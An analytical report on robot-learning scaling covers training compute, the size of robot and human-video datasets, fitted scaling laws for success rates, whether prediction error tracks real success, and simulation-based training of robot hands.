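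If a model's parameters affect what the robot does, Epoch AI includes all the training those parameters ever received in its compute total. The total for RT-2, for instance, includes the training of the vision-language model PaLI-X and of the two older models PaLI-X was built from. Epoch AI counts this inherited training on the reasoning that it improves a robot's perception and planning, but this means that robot compute can rise just because a developer starts from a bigger language model.

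Robot-specific training uses much less compute. Epoch AI could separate it out for only 10 of the 26 models, and the largest amount was about 10²³ FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. This table compares three ways of counting; the second row and the last column are calculated from Epoch AI's numbers.

| What is counted | Level in mid-2025 | Frontier line is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Trend through all 14 leading models | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 100 times |
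| Same trend without the two PaLM systems | about 10²⁴ FLOP | about 230 times |
| Largest robot-specific training run | about 10²³ FLOP | about 2,200 times |

Removing the PaLM systems barely changes the growth rate, because they fall near the middle of the period. Robot-specific compute may have grown at a different rate, but one maximum from ten models isn't enough to show a trend.

The series also leaves out compute used to run simulations or generate training data. Nvidia's Cosmos world models supplied data for GR00T N1, and the largest of them took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times the total that Epoch AI lists for GR00T N1. Cosmos serves other projects too, so attributing all of its training compute to GR00T N1 would be excessive, but leaving it all out understates the compute behind the model. The omission will grow as developers generate more of their data by computer.

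General-purpose models could distort the series in the other direction. The RoboColosseum benchmark already runs three general AI systems on real robots. Under Epoch AI's rule, if a frontier model controls a robot's actions on a real manipulation task, all of its training compute counts. The hundredfold gap would then disappear without any increase in the compute used for robotics.

Policies can also improve without more training compute. Epoch AI lists the same total training compute for π0 and π0.5, 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, yet π0.5 succeeded about twice as often as π0 on RoboChallenge's Table30.

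Epoch AI searched for larger runs until July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of any. Two later models may have used more compute. Generalist trained GEN-1, released in April 2026, with more compute than GEN-0, but gives no figure in FLOP. Nvidia presented GR00T 2 in November 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), built it on Cosmos. If the Cosmos model it used took as much compute to train as the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model, GR00T 2 would have the highest training compute in Epoch AI's series. That would still be only about a fifth of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the trend line reaches when extended to November 2026.

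### Episodes, hours and recordings of people

Robot datasets are measured in episodes (recordings of single attempts) or in hours, and the choice of unit can change which dataset is largest. In July 2026 the venture-capital firm Wing called Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories, the largest open robot dataset. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* (2026) puts it at about a million episodes on 22 types of robot. Two months later, Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* called ABC-130K the largest, with 3,500 hours.

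Episodes vary in length. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* lists DROID, a dataset from 2024, at 95,000 episodes and 500 hours, an average of 19 seconds per episode. A million episodes of that length would total about 5,300 hours. At 83 seconds, the length of Hugging Face's shirt-folding demonstrations, they would total about 23,000 hours. Developers may also use only part of a dataset. Qwen's team used three subsets of Open X-Embodiment, totaling about 600 hours.

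Robots in commercial use can produce more data than laboratories do. Ambi Robotics has collected 200,000 hours of data from its parcel-sorting machines, according to a seminar notice from MIT LIDS. That is far more than any open robot dataset contains, but it covers a narrow range of movements.

The biggest recent collections record people rather than robots. Workers wear a camera on the head or sensors on the hands while they do ordinary jobs. The recordings contain no robot motor commands. O'Shei (2026) explains in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that they also lack joint torques, touch and the limits of any particular gripper, though tracking the hands makes it feasible to translate the movements to a robot.

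Companies do not always separate robot data from data collected from people. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* compared the size of its corpus with the sizes of robot datasets. Five months later, Generalist wrote that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 had been trained on data from wearable devices on people, without any robot data. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) separates the sources more clearly, dividing Nvidia's data mixture for GR00T 2 into head-camera video, teleoperation and 10,184 hours with handheld grippers. About 92% of the total is video of people.

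Maniformer, a Chinese company with ties to the robot maker AgiBot, claims to have over a million hours of human recordings (City News Service, *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*). A research project that trains on annotated human video, summarized in Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), released a smaller public dataset.

| Unit | Date | Dataset | Size | Source |
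|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot episodes | 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | about 1,000,000 | Wing |
| Robot episodes | 2024 | DROID | 95,000 | *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* |
| Robot hours | 2024 | DROID | 500 | *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* |
| Robot hours | 2025 | AgiBot World-Beta | under 3,500 | upper limit from Understanding AI |
| Robot hours | 2025 | Ambi Robotics' working machines | 200,000 | MIT LIDS |
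| Robot hours | by September 2026 | ABC-130K | 3,500 | Understanding AI |
| Robot hours | November 2026 | GR00T 2, teleoperation | 23,500 | *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* |
| Hours of people | November 2025 | GEN-0 corpus | 270,000 | Generalist |
| Hours of people | April 2026 | GEN-1 corpus | over 500,000 | Generalist |
| Hours of people | November 2026 | Open-HumanWAM-50K | 50,000 | Le Fil Robotique |
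| Hours of people | November 2026 | GR00T 2, head-camera video | 402,730 | *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* |
| Hours of people | November 2026 | Nvidia Human-1M | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 public | O’Shei |
| Hours of people | by November 2026 | Maniformer | over 1,000,000 | City News Service |

AgiBot World-Beta, an open dataset of humanoid manipulation, can be no larger than ABC-130K, because ABC-130K was the largest open robot dataset in September 2026. The company figures are the companies' own claims.

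Fast growth in this table is not necessarily exponential. Generalist's corpus nearly doubled in five months, from 270,000 hours to more than 500,000. But the company was already adding over 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and a steady rate of about 10,600 a week would explain the whole increase. At that rate, the next doubling would take about eleven months and the one after it nearly two years. Generalist said that collection was speeding up, but two totals are not enough to calculate by how much.

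### The limits of teleoperation

Developers of language models began with a huge stock of existing text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training sets for these models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Robotics has no such stock of existing data, so someone has to produce each hour of demonstrations.

For teleoperation, the yield is roughly

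usable hours per year = operators × hours each works per year × share of recordings worth keeping.

An operator who works 2,000 hours a year produces at most 2,000 hours of data. Collecting a million usable hours in a year therefore takes 500 operators if every recording is good, and 2,000 if only a quarter are. Faster chips let a developer train faster on those recordings, but they don't reduce the time needed to make them. Simulation output, however, grows with compute.

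Every operator also needs a robot to steer. Potter considers the cost of the robot and the operator the biggest drawback. He adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. In *Take Ten-Thousand*, Chen's report on data collection in Beijing, a researcher describes operators with fatigue and joint pain, and equipment that could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set. China reportedly had 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025.

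Spending more can ease these limits somewhat. Scale AI, a data company, told IBM that it had collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data within a year. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* does not say how many of those hours were teleoperated and how many were autonomous. By the formula above, 50 full-time operators could produce that amount if nothing went to waste. Continuing to double yearly output is difficult because each doubling requires twice as many operators and robots, unless they waste less.

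Wearable cameras can collect data without a robot, but a person still has to wear them. One start-up, Shift, offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could record its cleaners with cameras under the brims of their caps. Maniformer has delivered more than 20,000 devices, so its million hours of data come to only about 50 hours per device.

Figure claims a much faster rate. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports the company's claim that over 86,000 people contribute to its Index collection each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, or four hours a week per contributor. At that pace Figure would collect as much as GEN-1's whole corpus in ten days, though the rate does not measure how much of the video is useful.

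### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi Robotics. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. Goldberg writes that at that rate, a robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

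Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot movement. It also assumes that a robot needs as much new data as a vision-language model did, although a vision-language-action model starts with what a vision-language model has already learned. It counts only recordings that include robot motion commands. Its least realistic assumption is that collection stays at about one year of data per year. If the amount collected each year doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years of data after 17 years. Goldberg argues that the field needs a better source of data than teleoperation, and he does not expect general-purpose robots to take 100,000 years.

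The gap is much smaller if human video counts. A million hours of video is 114 years, which is short by a factor of about 900. GR00T 2's teleoperated data amounts to 2.7 years, which is short by a factor of about 37,000. Goldberg was sceptical of video in 2025 because recovering precise finger movements from flat images was an unsolved problem, even though YouTube held about 35,000 years of footage. The newer collections avoid part of this difficulty by tracking the head and hands during recording.

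Company tests suggest that such data improves robot performance. In Nvidia's test of 72 tasks, success on a real robot rose from 50% to 70% as the share of human video went from zero to 100%. In 30 unfamiliar homes, Figure's robot succeeded in 56% of 420 attempts at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, compared with 8.3% for a version without pretraining on Index. Neither result shows that an hour of video is as useful as an hour of teleoperation, and Figure still trained the robot on separate data for the three chores.

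Nvidia also reports that GR00T 2 reached 95% success across 50 new tasks after five demonstrations of each, which took less than three minutes of robot time per task. If that held generally, robots would need far less teleoperation than Goldberg's comparison implies. But Infobae notes that Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which GR00T 2 had already exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations, so the selection partly explains the high average.

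Goldberg prefers data from robots that do paid work. Over four years, Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of operation while sorting more than 100 million packages, with human operators helping when they dropped one. A fleet of 10,000 robots running around the clock would record 100,000 years in a decade. Even a total that large can consist of repetitive data. Ambi's machines sorted about one parcel every seven seconds, whereas a general-purpose robot needs data from varied tasks. Goldberg proposes expanding gradually from one skill to related ones. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, described to Understanding AI a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which robots must already be fairly useful before anyone will deploy enough of them to gather the data.

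### Would more data release unused compute?

A compute overhang is computing power that developers could already use but cannot yet turn into better models. Epoch AI infers that robotics has one because many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that train far larger models in other fields. Those laboratories have the chips and are willing to spend heavily, so something else must be holding robot training back. Epoch AI suggests that the causes are scarce data and hardware constraints, and argues that easing them could bring faster gains.

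In Generalist's experiments, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early as the company added recordings, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving, so a larger dataset made larger models worth training. Generalist says its equipment can process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training. At that rate, one pass through all 270,000 hours would take about four and a half days, which suggests that a developer can run out of new recordings long before it runs out of computing time.

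But a million hours of data would not by itself bring training compute to the frontier. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of data that a model processes. Suppose each hour of recording becomes a million tokens, or about 280 per second (an invented figure, chosen for easy arithmetic). One pass through a million hours by a model with 7 billion parameters then takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than Epoch AI's total for π0. Matching the frontier line of August 2025 would take about 5,000 times as much compute. Even with the 100 million hours that Maniformer hopes to reach, larger models or repeated passes would have to raise compute by another factor of about 50.

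Hardware limits how large a robot's model can be, because the robot has to compute its next movement while the current one is under way. Nvidia made a smaller version of GR00T 2 to run inside a humanoid, where each prediction takes 124 milliseconds. For long tasks, Nvidia paired GR00T 2 with a separate reasoning model that divides the work into steps. When a robot used this combination to sort rubbish, it waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, a delay that more data would not shorten.

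The reasoning model, however, offers a way to use the existing compute overhang without collecting much more robot data. With it, GR00T 2 assembled toys from scattered parts in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 without it.

A direct test for an overhang would check whether robot-specific compute jumped as data became plentiful in 2025 and 2026. Generalist used more compute and more data for GEN-1 than for GEN-0, and reports that average success on a set of tasks rose from 64% to 99%. The company also changed its algorithms, added reinforcement learning and improved how it runs the trained model. It gives no FLOP figure or comparison that changes only compute, so the result is compatible with an overhang but doesn't establish one.

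If Epoch AI is right, extrapolating past growth in robot training compute could give forecasts that are too low or too high. The trend is 4.5-fold growth a year, but robot compute would have to grow 50-fold a year to close a hundredfold gap in two years while frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year. Growth would then fall back to the frontier's rate, so a curve fitted during the catch-up would predict far too much compute afterwards.

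## Scaling laws that link data and compute to success rates

Growth in data and compute matters to a forecast only if it makes robots succeed more often. The usual formula for that link is the power law for data with a floor added:

error rate = (A/D)^α + E.

As before, D is the amount of data, usually counted in demonstrations, and α is the scaling exponent. E is the error floor, which remains however much data the developer adds, for instance because no camera has a clear view of the gripper. A is larger for harder tasks, and when E is zero, A equals the amount of data at which the formula gives a 100% error rate. Researchers use the same formula for model size and training compute, with different constants.

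When E is zero, A cancels out of any comparison between two error rates, and the extra data needed depends only on α:

data multiple = (old error rate / new error rate)^(1/α).

Because α is well below 1 in most robot studies, the exponent 1/α is large, and small changes in α greatly change the result.

### Sartor and Thompson's meta-analysis

The broadest set of exponents comes from Sartor and Thompson, who screened 327 papers on foundation models and language models in robotics. Only 13% of them tested how success rates changed with scale. Sartor and Thompson fitted the formula separately to each series of results with at least three points, such as one policy's success rate on one task at three training set sizes, and averaged the exponents. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

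| What grows | Number of fits | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median exponent | Growth that halves the error, at the median | Growth that halves the error, at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 (0.236 to 0.317) | 0.217 | 24 times | 12 times |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 (0.155 to 0.337) | 0.172 | 56 times | 17 times |
| Training compute | 24 | 0.141 (0.093 to 0.189) | 0.105 | 736 times | 136 times |

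Sartor and Thompson describe the multiples at the median as the increases needed for "doubling performance", but mathematically these increases halve the error. For example, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time would rise to 85%.

The evidence for the compute row is much weaker than for the other two because all 24 fits come from a single paper, which covered six groups of tasks and four ways of adapting a model. Its experiments varied the number of passes through the training data, so the exponent mostly measures the benefit of training longer on the same demonstrations. The largest run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/5,500 of Epoch AI's total for π0. Forecasters can therefore learn little from the figure of 736 about what bigger pretraining runs will achieve.

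The exponent for data depends heavily on the test conditions. It averaged 0.389 over 15 fits in which the robot faced conditions it had seen in training, and 0.155 over 27 fits with unseen conditions. In most papers, it was unclear whether the test conditions had been seen in training. The papers run only to the end of 2024, so they predate π0.5 and the large collections of human video.

### From 70% to 99%

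The median of the best success rates in Sartor and Thompson's dataset was 70%. Buyers often want 99% or more, which means cutting the error rate from 30% to 1%, a factor of 30. With E set to zero, the mean exponent for seen conditions gives

30^(1/0.389) ≈ 6,300 times the data,

and the mean exponent for unseen conditions gives

30^(1/0.155) ≈ 3.4 billion times the data.

Suppose the policy reached 70% success after 1,000 demonstrations of 83 seconds each, the length of Hugging Face's shirt-folding demonstrations. The first multiple would then require about 145,000 hours of recordings, less than Generalist has already collected from people wearing its devices. The second would require about 78 billion hours, far too many to record in practice.

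The second figure, however, is far too uncertain to use as a forecast. The 95% interval for the unseen-condition mean runs from 0.094 to 0.216, and the corresponding data multiples run from 5 quadrillion down to 7 million. When Sartor and Thompson leave out the poorest fits, which include 9 of the 27 for unseen conditions, the mean rises to 0.215 and the data multiple falls from 3.4 billion to about 7 million. The example does show that the last few percentage points take a lot of data under a power law, and much more if the robot must also cope with unfamiliar homes and objects.

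### How well the fits hold up

Many of the fits rest on very few measurements. Sartor and Thompson found 424 series, but 210 of them had only two points, too few to fit the formula. Many others had just three. The formula has three adjustable numbers (A, α and E), so it can often pass exactly through three points even if the true relationship is something else. The power laws had a median R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.60 for straight lines, but a straight line has only two adjustable numbers and would usually fit worse anyway. The typical series also covered only a tenfold range of data, so a 6,300-fold extrapolation extends nearly four orders of magnitude beyond data that span only one.

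The averages leave out the 13% of fits whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Dropping any fits with exponents below 0, where errors rose with more data, makes scaling look more effective than it was. Dropping any with exponents above 1, where errors fell unusually fast, makes it look less effective. Such fast improvement does occur on real robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports results from a cheap arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. A policy called ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 after 100. Its error rate fell by a factor of 13 while the data grew by a factor of about 8, which implies an exponent of 1.2.

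Hardly anything is known about E, and it matters most at high success rates. If E is 1%, no amount of data will produce a 99% success rate. If E is 0.5%, more data has to reduce the rest of the error from 29.5% to 0.5%, and the data multiple for seen conditions rises from 6,300 to about 36,000. Measurements that stop at a 30% error rate cannot show whether E is 0, 0.5% or 1%, because the three curves are almost identical up to that point.

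The exponent also depends on how often the robot already succeeds. If the failure rate of each step in a ten-step task follows a power law, the exponent for the whole task is about one-eighth of the single-step exponent when each step succeeds 70% of the time, and nearly equal to it when each step succeeds 99% of the time. Robots usually start with lower success rates in unseen conditions, so this effect may explain part of the gap between 0.155 and 0.389. If so, the unseen-condition exponent would rise as policies improved, and the estimate of 3.4 billion would be much too high.

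Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves notably faster with scale than language model performance does, since the exponents for language are between 0.05 and 0.1. But these exponents describe different measures. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. It has no maximum of 100%, and it can't reach zero because text is never fully predictable. A robot's error rate is the share of tasks it fails, which depends on the tasks the researchers chose. A fairer comparison would use prediction loss for both. Sartor and Thompson cite a 2024 study by Pearce and colleagues that used prediction loss for imitation learning and world models and found compute exponents from 0.03 to 0.31, a range that includes the exponents for language.

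### Why the kind of data matters

The number of demonstrations in a dataset doesn't measure how much new information each one adds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that robot trajectories are highly correlated, so much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. For example, in a thousand recordings of the same cup on the same table, those after the first few dozen add little.

In the most careful test of this, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. Most of the experiments used two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the team collected 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one environment, 120 in each of 32 environments with one object, and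 120 in each of 32 environments with a different object in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, environments or object-environment pairs, using different shares of the demonstrations for each. They tested every policy on objects or environments that were not in its training data.

The diversity of environments and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, or 400 demonstrations with 8 pairs and 1,600 with 32. Adding pairs kept improving performance, and the shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of objects, environments or pairs. According to Sartor and Thompson, the exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, several times the average they found for unseen conditions. With exponents in that range, reducing the shortfall by a factor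 of 30 would take about 56 to 2,000 times as many objects or environments, rather than billions of times as many demonstrations.

Lin and colleagues used their fit to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 environment-object pairs to reach a score of 0.99, and left testing this to future work. That is 37 times the largest number of pairs they had tried. They also fitted the curve without a floor E, because six data points were too few to estimate one, so the true number could be higher or the score could be unreachable. The score also gives partial credit, with each rollout of the mouse task worth up to six points, so an average of 0.99 is compatible with any success rate from 94% to 100%.

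Still, the prediction is practical to test. Four people collected data on 32 pairs for each of two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of rollouts in new environments. At that pace, the same four people would need about 19 afternoons to cover 1,191 pairs, provided they could find enough rooms.

Other researchers have since scaled other kinds of variety. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies, including humanoids and four- and six-legged robots, and then ran it on real robots without further training.

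In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that extra demonstrations reduced failures more slowly when a task required more precision. They trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between the two. The failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent fell from 0.72 at a clearance of 10 mm to 0.35 at 5 mm and 0.19 at 4 mm. Halving the failures therefore took about 2.6 times the data at 10 mm and 38 times at 4 mm. Xu and colleagues estimate that no amount of data would make the system work below a clearance of 2.35 mm. They didn't test clearances below 4 mm, so this limit is an extrapolation too.

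Removing the robot's wrist camera raised the limit to 3.85 mm. Using direct insertions as demonstrations, instead of cautious ones with extra movements to line up the peg, lowered it to 1.27 mm. Direct insertion failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the team trained only on the successes, which gave the policy clearer examples to copy. A better camera or cleaner demonstrations can therefore make a task possible when more of the same data cannot.

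Model size is just as hard to reduce to one number. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the part of their policy that processes images, the score on the pouring task rose from 0.66 to 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates movements produced no similar gain, and the largest version scored slightly worse. *ScaleVLA* (2026) concentrates on the part that helped. It compares vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters as the basis of a policy, using the same robot demonstrations for each. It argues that developers should make fuller use of the largest models.

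### Claims from 2025 and 2026

The recent claims are based on far more data than the studies in Sartor and Thompson's meta-analysis, but most of them fit the scaling law to prediction error rather than success rate. Prediction error, sometimes reported as validation loss or held-out error, compares the actions a policy predicts with those in recordings it did not train on. Researchers can compute it in minutes without running a robot.

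Generalist announced in November 2025 that its GEN-0 models' error in predicting the next action follows a power law in the amount of pretraining data. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks. For handling clothes, it says the fit can predict performance, measured by this error, after pretraining on a billion recorded trajectories. Generalist also compared models on real robots, with testers who did not know which model was running, and reports that success rates rose with more pretraining. It did not publish a formula for success rates. *Physical AI* notes that the evidence is a company blog post without peer review.

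Generalist reports high success rates for GEN-1 but no scaling law. Average success was 19% for models without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. On one task, servicing robot vacuum cleaners, the rates were 2%, 50% and 99%. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the average error rate fell by a factor of 36 while the data nearly doubled. If data alone had caused this, the exponent would be 5.8, about 20 times Sartor and Thompson's mean. Most of the gain must have come from the company's other changes or from its choice of tasks. Generalist acknowledges that not all the tasks it attempted reached 99%.

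This seriously weakens arguments from scaling laws that high reliability is far away. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds data and keeps everything else the same, but developers rarely keep everything else the same for long. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) makes a similar case from open data, describing a pretraining method that produced highly competitive results with a fixed amount of robot data and only 16 GPUs.

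*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) measured both prediction error and real performance. The team, mostly from Nvidia, pretrained versions of a model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people. They fine-tuned each version on five tasks for a robot with human-like hands, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and sorting cards. Average task completion, a score with partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The team trained each policy twice and usually ran ten trials of each copy, so each average comes from roughly 100 trials. That is enough to establish a gain of this size, but not the exact shape of the curve.

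Their scaling law describes prediction error on human video:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D),

with D in hours. It fits the five points almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9983, but the published version can't be right. The formula reaches zero at about 3,000 hours and gives a negative error at 20,000, whereas the quantity it describes is an average of squares and can never be negative. The numbers would make sense if D were in thousands of hours. Even then the formula would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it must stop working somewhere before that.

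The choice of curve matters even more for the completion scores. A straight line against the logarithm of the data, drawn through the first and last scores, gains about 9.5 points per doubling of the data and reaches 0.99 at roughly 155,000 hours. A power law through the same two scores has an exponent of 0.29, close to Sartor and Thompson's mean, and reaches 0.99 at about 1.9 billion hours. Several companies already have more than 155,000 hours of data, but nobody is close to 1.9 billion. Zheng and colleagues say they do not extrapolate beyond the range they measured.

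The closest thing to an independent check is *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), which increased human video a hundredfold, from about 18 to 1,850 hours, while keeping the robot data fixed. It tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions. The error in predicting where the robot's wrist should move fell by 10% to 20%. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently decline, which is a bad sign for tasks that need dexterous fingers.

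Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose only slightly, from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. Either gain could be due to chance, since with 240 rollouts per policy the 95% interval for each runs from about −3 to +14 or +15 percentage points. Taken at face value, the vision-language-action model's gain implies an exponent of 0.02, compared with 0.29 for *EgoScale*.

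The *EgoScale* and *EgoStudy* results could both hold if human video helps mainly in large amounts or when robot data is scarce. The smallest amount of human video in *EgoScale* was 1,000 hours, more than half of the *EgoStudy* maximum, and its pretraining in this experiment used no robot data. Every *EgoStudy* model also learned from about 350 hours of robot recordings, which may have left less for human video to add. *EgoStudy* supports Lin and colleagues on diversity. Models that used human video from a single dataset had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of models that used a similar amount from several sources.

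| Work | What grew | What the trend describes | Evidence on success | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, Generalist | Pretraining data | Prediction error | Real robots, no formula | The company |
| GEN-1, Generalist | Data, compute and methods together | No fitted trend | Real robots | The company |
| *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues | Human video | Prediction error on human video | Real robots, partial credit | The developers |
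| *The Curse of Precision*, Xu and colleagues | Demonstrations | Failure rate | Simulation only | The researchers |
| *EgoStudy*, Yuan and colleagues | Human video | Prediction error on robot data | Simulation only | A group separate from Nvidia and Generalist |

Two further studies fitted scaling laws to prediction error. *Mind to Hand* (2025) kept model size fixed and found that a law designed for limited data closely matched the observed losses. *RoboJEPA* (2026) examined how well world models predict as training compute grows, and tested each formula on larger models left out of the fit. The standard power law had two to three times the error of a version whose exponent can change with compute. Forecasts of success rates may have the same problem, since they nearly always assume a constant exponent and are seldom tested on larger models.

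### Does prediction error track real success?

The GEN-0 and *EgoScale* laws would be nearly as useful as laws for success rates if prediction error reliably tracked success. Zheng and colleagues believe it does, because the versions of their model with lower error also completed more of the real tasks. But they compared only five amounts of data, and more data improved both measures. Any two measures that improve with data will appear to track each other in such a comparison, even if one doesn't help predict the other once the amount of data is known.

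Cowling tested whether prediction error helps predict success beyond what the number of demonstrations already predicts. He used 930 real rollouts from *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which had set aside 25 demonstrations for measuring prediction error. The rollouts covered 82 trained versions of four policies, including π0.5. For each policy, versions with lower prediction error succeeded more often. For ACT, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.88, where −1 would mean that the order by error was exactly the reverse of the order by success. But the number of demonstrations alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.89. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, prediction error did not reliably indicate which would do better.

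Prediction error was misleading for comparing different types of policy. After training on 200 demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. The policy with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts over the whole study. The reversal arises partly because Cowling scored some policies on predictions further into the future, which are harder. But the Diffusion Policy version failed mainly because the arm never left its starting position, which happened in 96% of its rollouts. Recorded demonstrations can't reveal this fault, because the human operator always moved the arm.

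The study is small, with one author, one inexpensive arm and one task, so its exact correlations may not hold for large pretrained models. But its basic finding is not new. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both chose not to use prediction error as their main measure because it often failed to match performance. Cowling also cites an earlier study in which the version with the lowest validation loss performed 50% to 100% worse than the best one.

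Prediction error tracked success much better in rollouts where the arm started to move. For one of the policies, SmolVLA, the correlation between the two in those rollouts was −0.81. Cowling therefore recommends reporting failures to start separately from the success rate in rollouts that do start. This separation also matters for forecasting, because failures to start can disappear abruptly. Cutting the idle seconds from the beginning of each demonstration raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 5% to 49%, with no new demonstrations and no sign in the prediction error that an improvement was coming.

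## Simulation as a source of training and as a test

A simulated robot needs no operator and never wears out, so developers use simulation to train and test policies. Its usefulness for either purpose depends on how closely the simulated robot matches a real one, which researchers have to measure.

### Training a robot hand in simulation

OpenAI's work on a robot hand is the best-known early example of the whole process. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, taught a five-fingered hand to turn a block in its palm to any requested orientation. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, with no training on the real hand.

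The team first built a digital model of the hand and block in a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. They adjusted the model to match the real hand more closely, but it was still only approximate. For example, it treated contacts as rigid, although real surfaces give a little under pressure. They also withheld the hand's touch readings from the policy because these would have been hard to simulate.

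The next step was domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics and appearance at random so that a policy can't rely on any single version being right. At the start of each attempt, the computer randomly scaled the masses by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5, the friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and the block's dimensions by 0.95 to 1.05. It also delayed some movements and pushed the block with small random forces. For the separate network that located the block in camera images, the computer varied the lighting, textures and camera positions. If the ranges are wide enough, the real hand falls within the variation the policy was trained on.

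Training ran on 6,144 processor cores, which together generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. Each core ran about three times faster than real time, so most of the speed came from running thousands of simulations in parallel. The policy earned points for turning the block towards the target and lost 20 for dropping it. Learning the task took about 3 years of experience in the plain simulator and about 100 years with full randomisation.

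The team then moved the policy to the real hand and counted consecutive successful rotations, up to 50 per trial. The median over ten trials was 13, compared with 50 in simulation. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of 0. Memory let the policy adapt to the block it was holding, and versions without it had a median of about 3.

OpenAI used real measurements only to calibrate the simulator. Many developers now also correct the policy itself, by training it on simulated and real demonstrations together. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual formula for this co-training:

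L = λ · L_sim + (1 − λ) · L_real,

where L_sim and L_real are the imitation losses on the two kinds of data and λ is the probability that a training example comes from simulation. Suppose a developer has 10,000 simulated demonstrations and 100 real ones, and sets λ to 0.9 (invented numbers). Each real demonstration then appears about 11 times as often in training as each simulated one, which keeps the real data from being swamped.

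### The Rubik's cube and what followed

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used the same type of hand with an object that was harder to manipulate. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn the physical movements. The team also automated the choice of randomisation ranges. Training began with a single version of the simulator, and the software widened each range when the policy did well at its edge. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

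The real hand completed a sequence of 26 face turns, as many as the hardest scrambles need, in 2 of 10 trials. It got at least halfway in 6. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the 20% success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. The full sequence took 43 movements, including flips of the whole cube, so a 20% success rate corresponds to about 96% per movement if failures are independent. These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras measured the angles instead, the hand never completed the sequence and got halfway in 2 of 10 trials.

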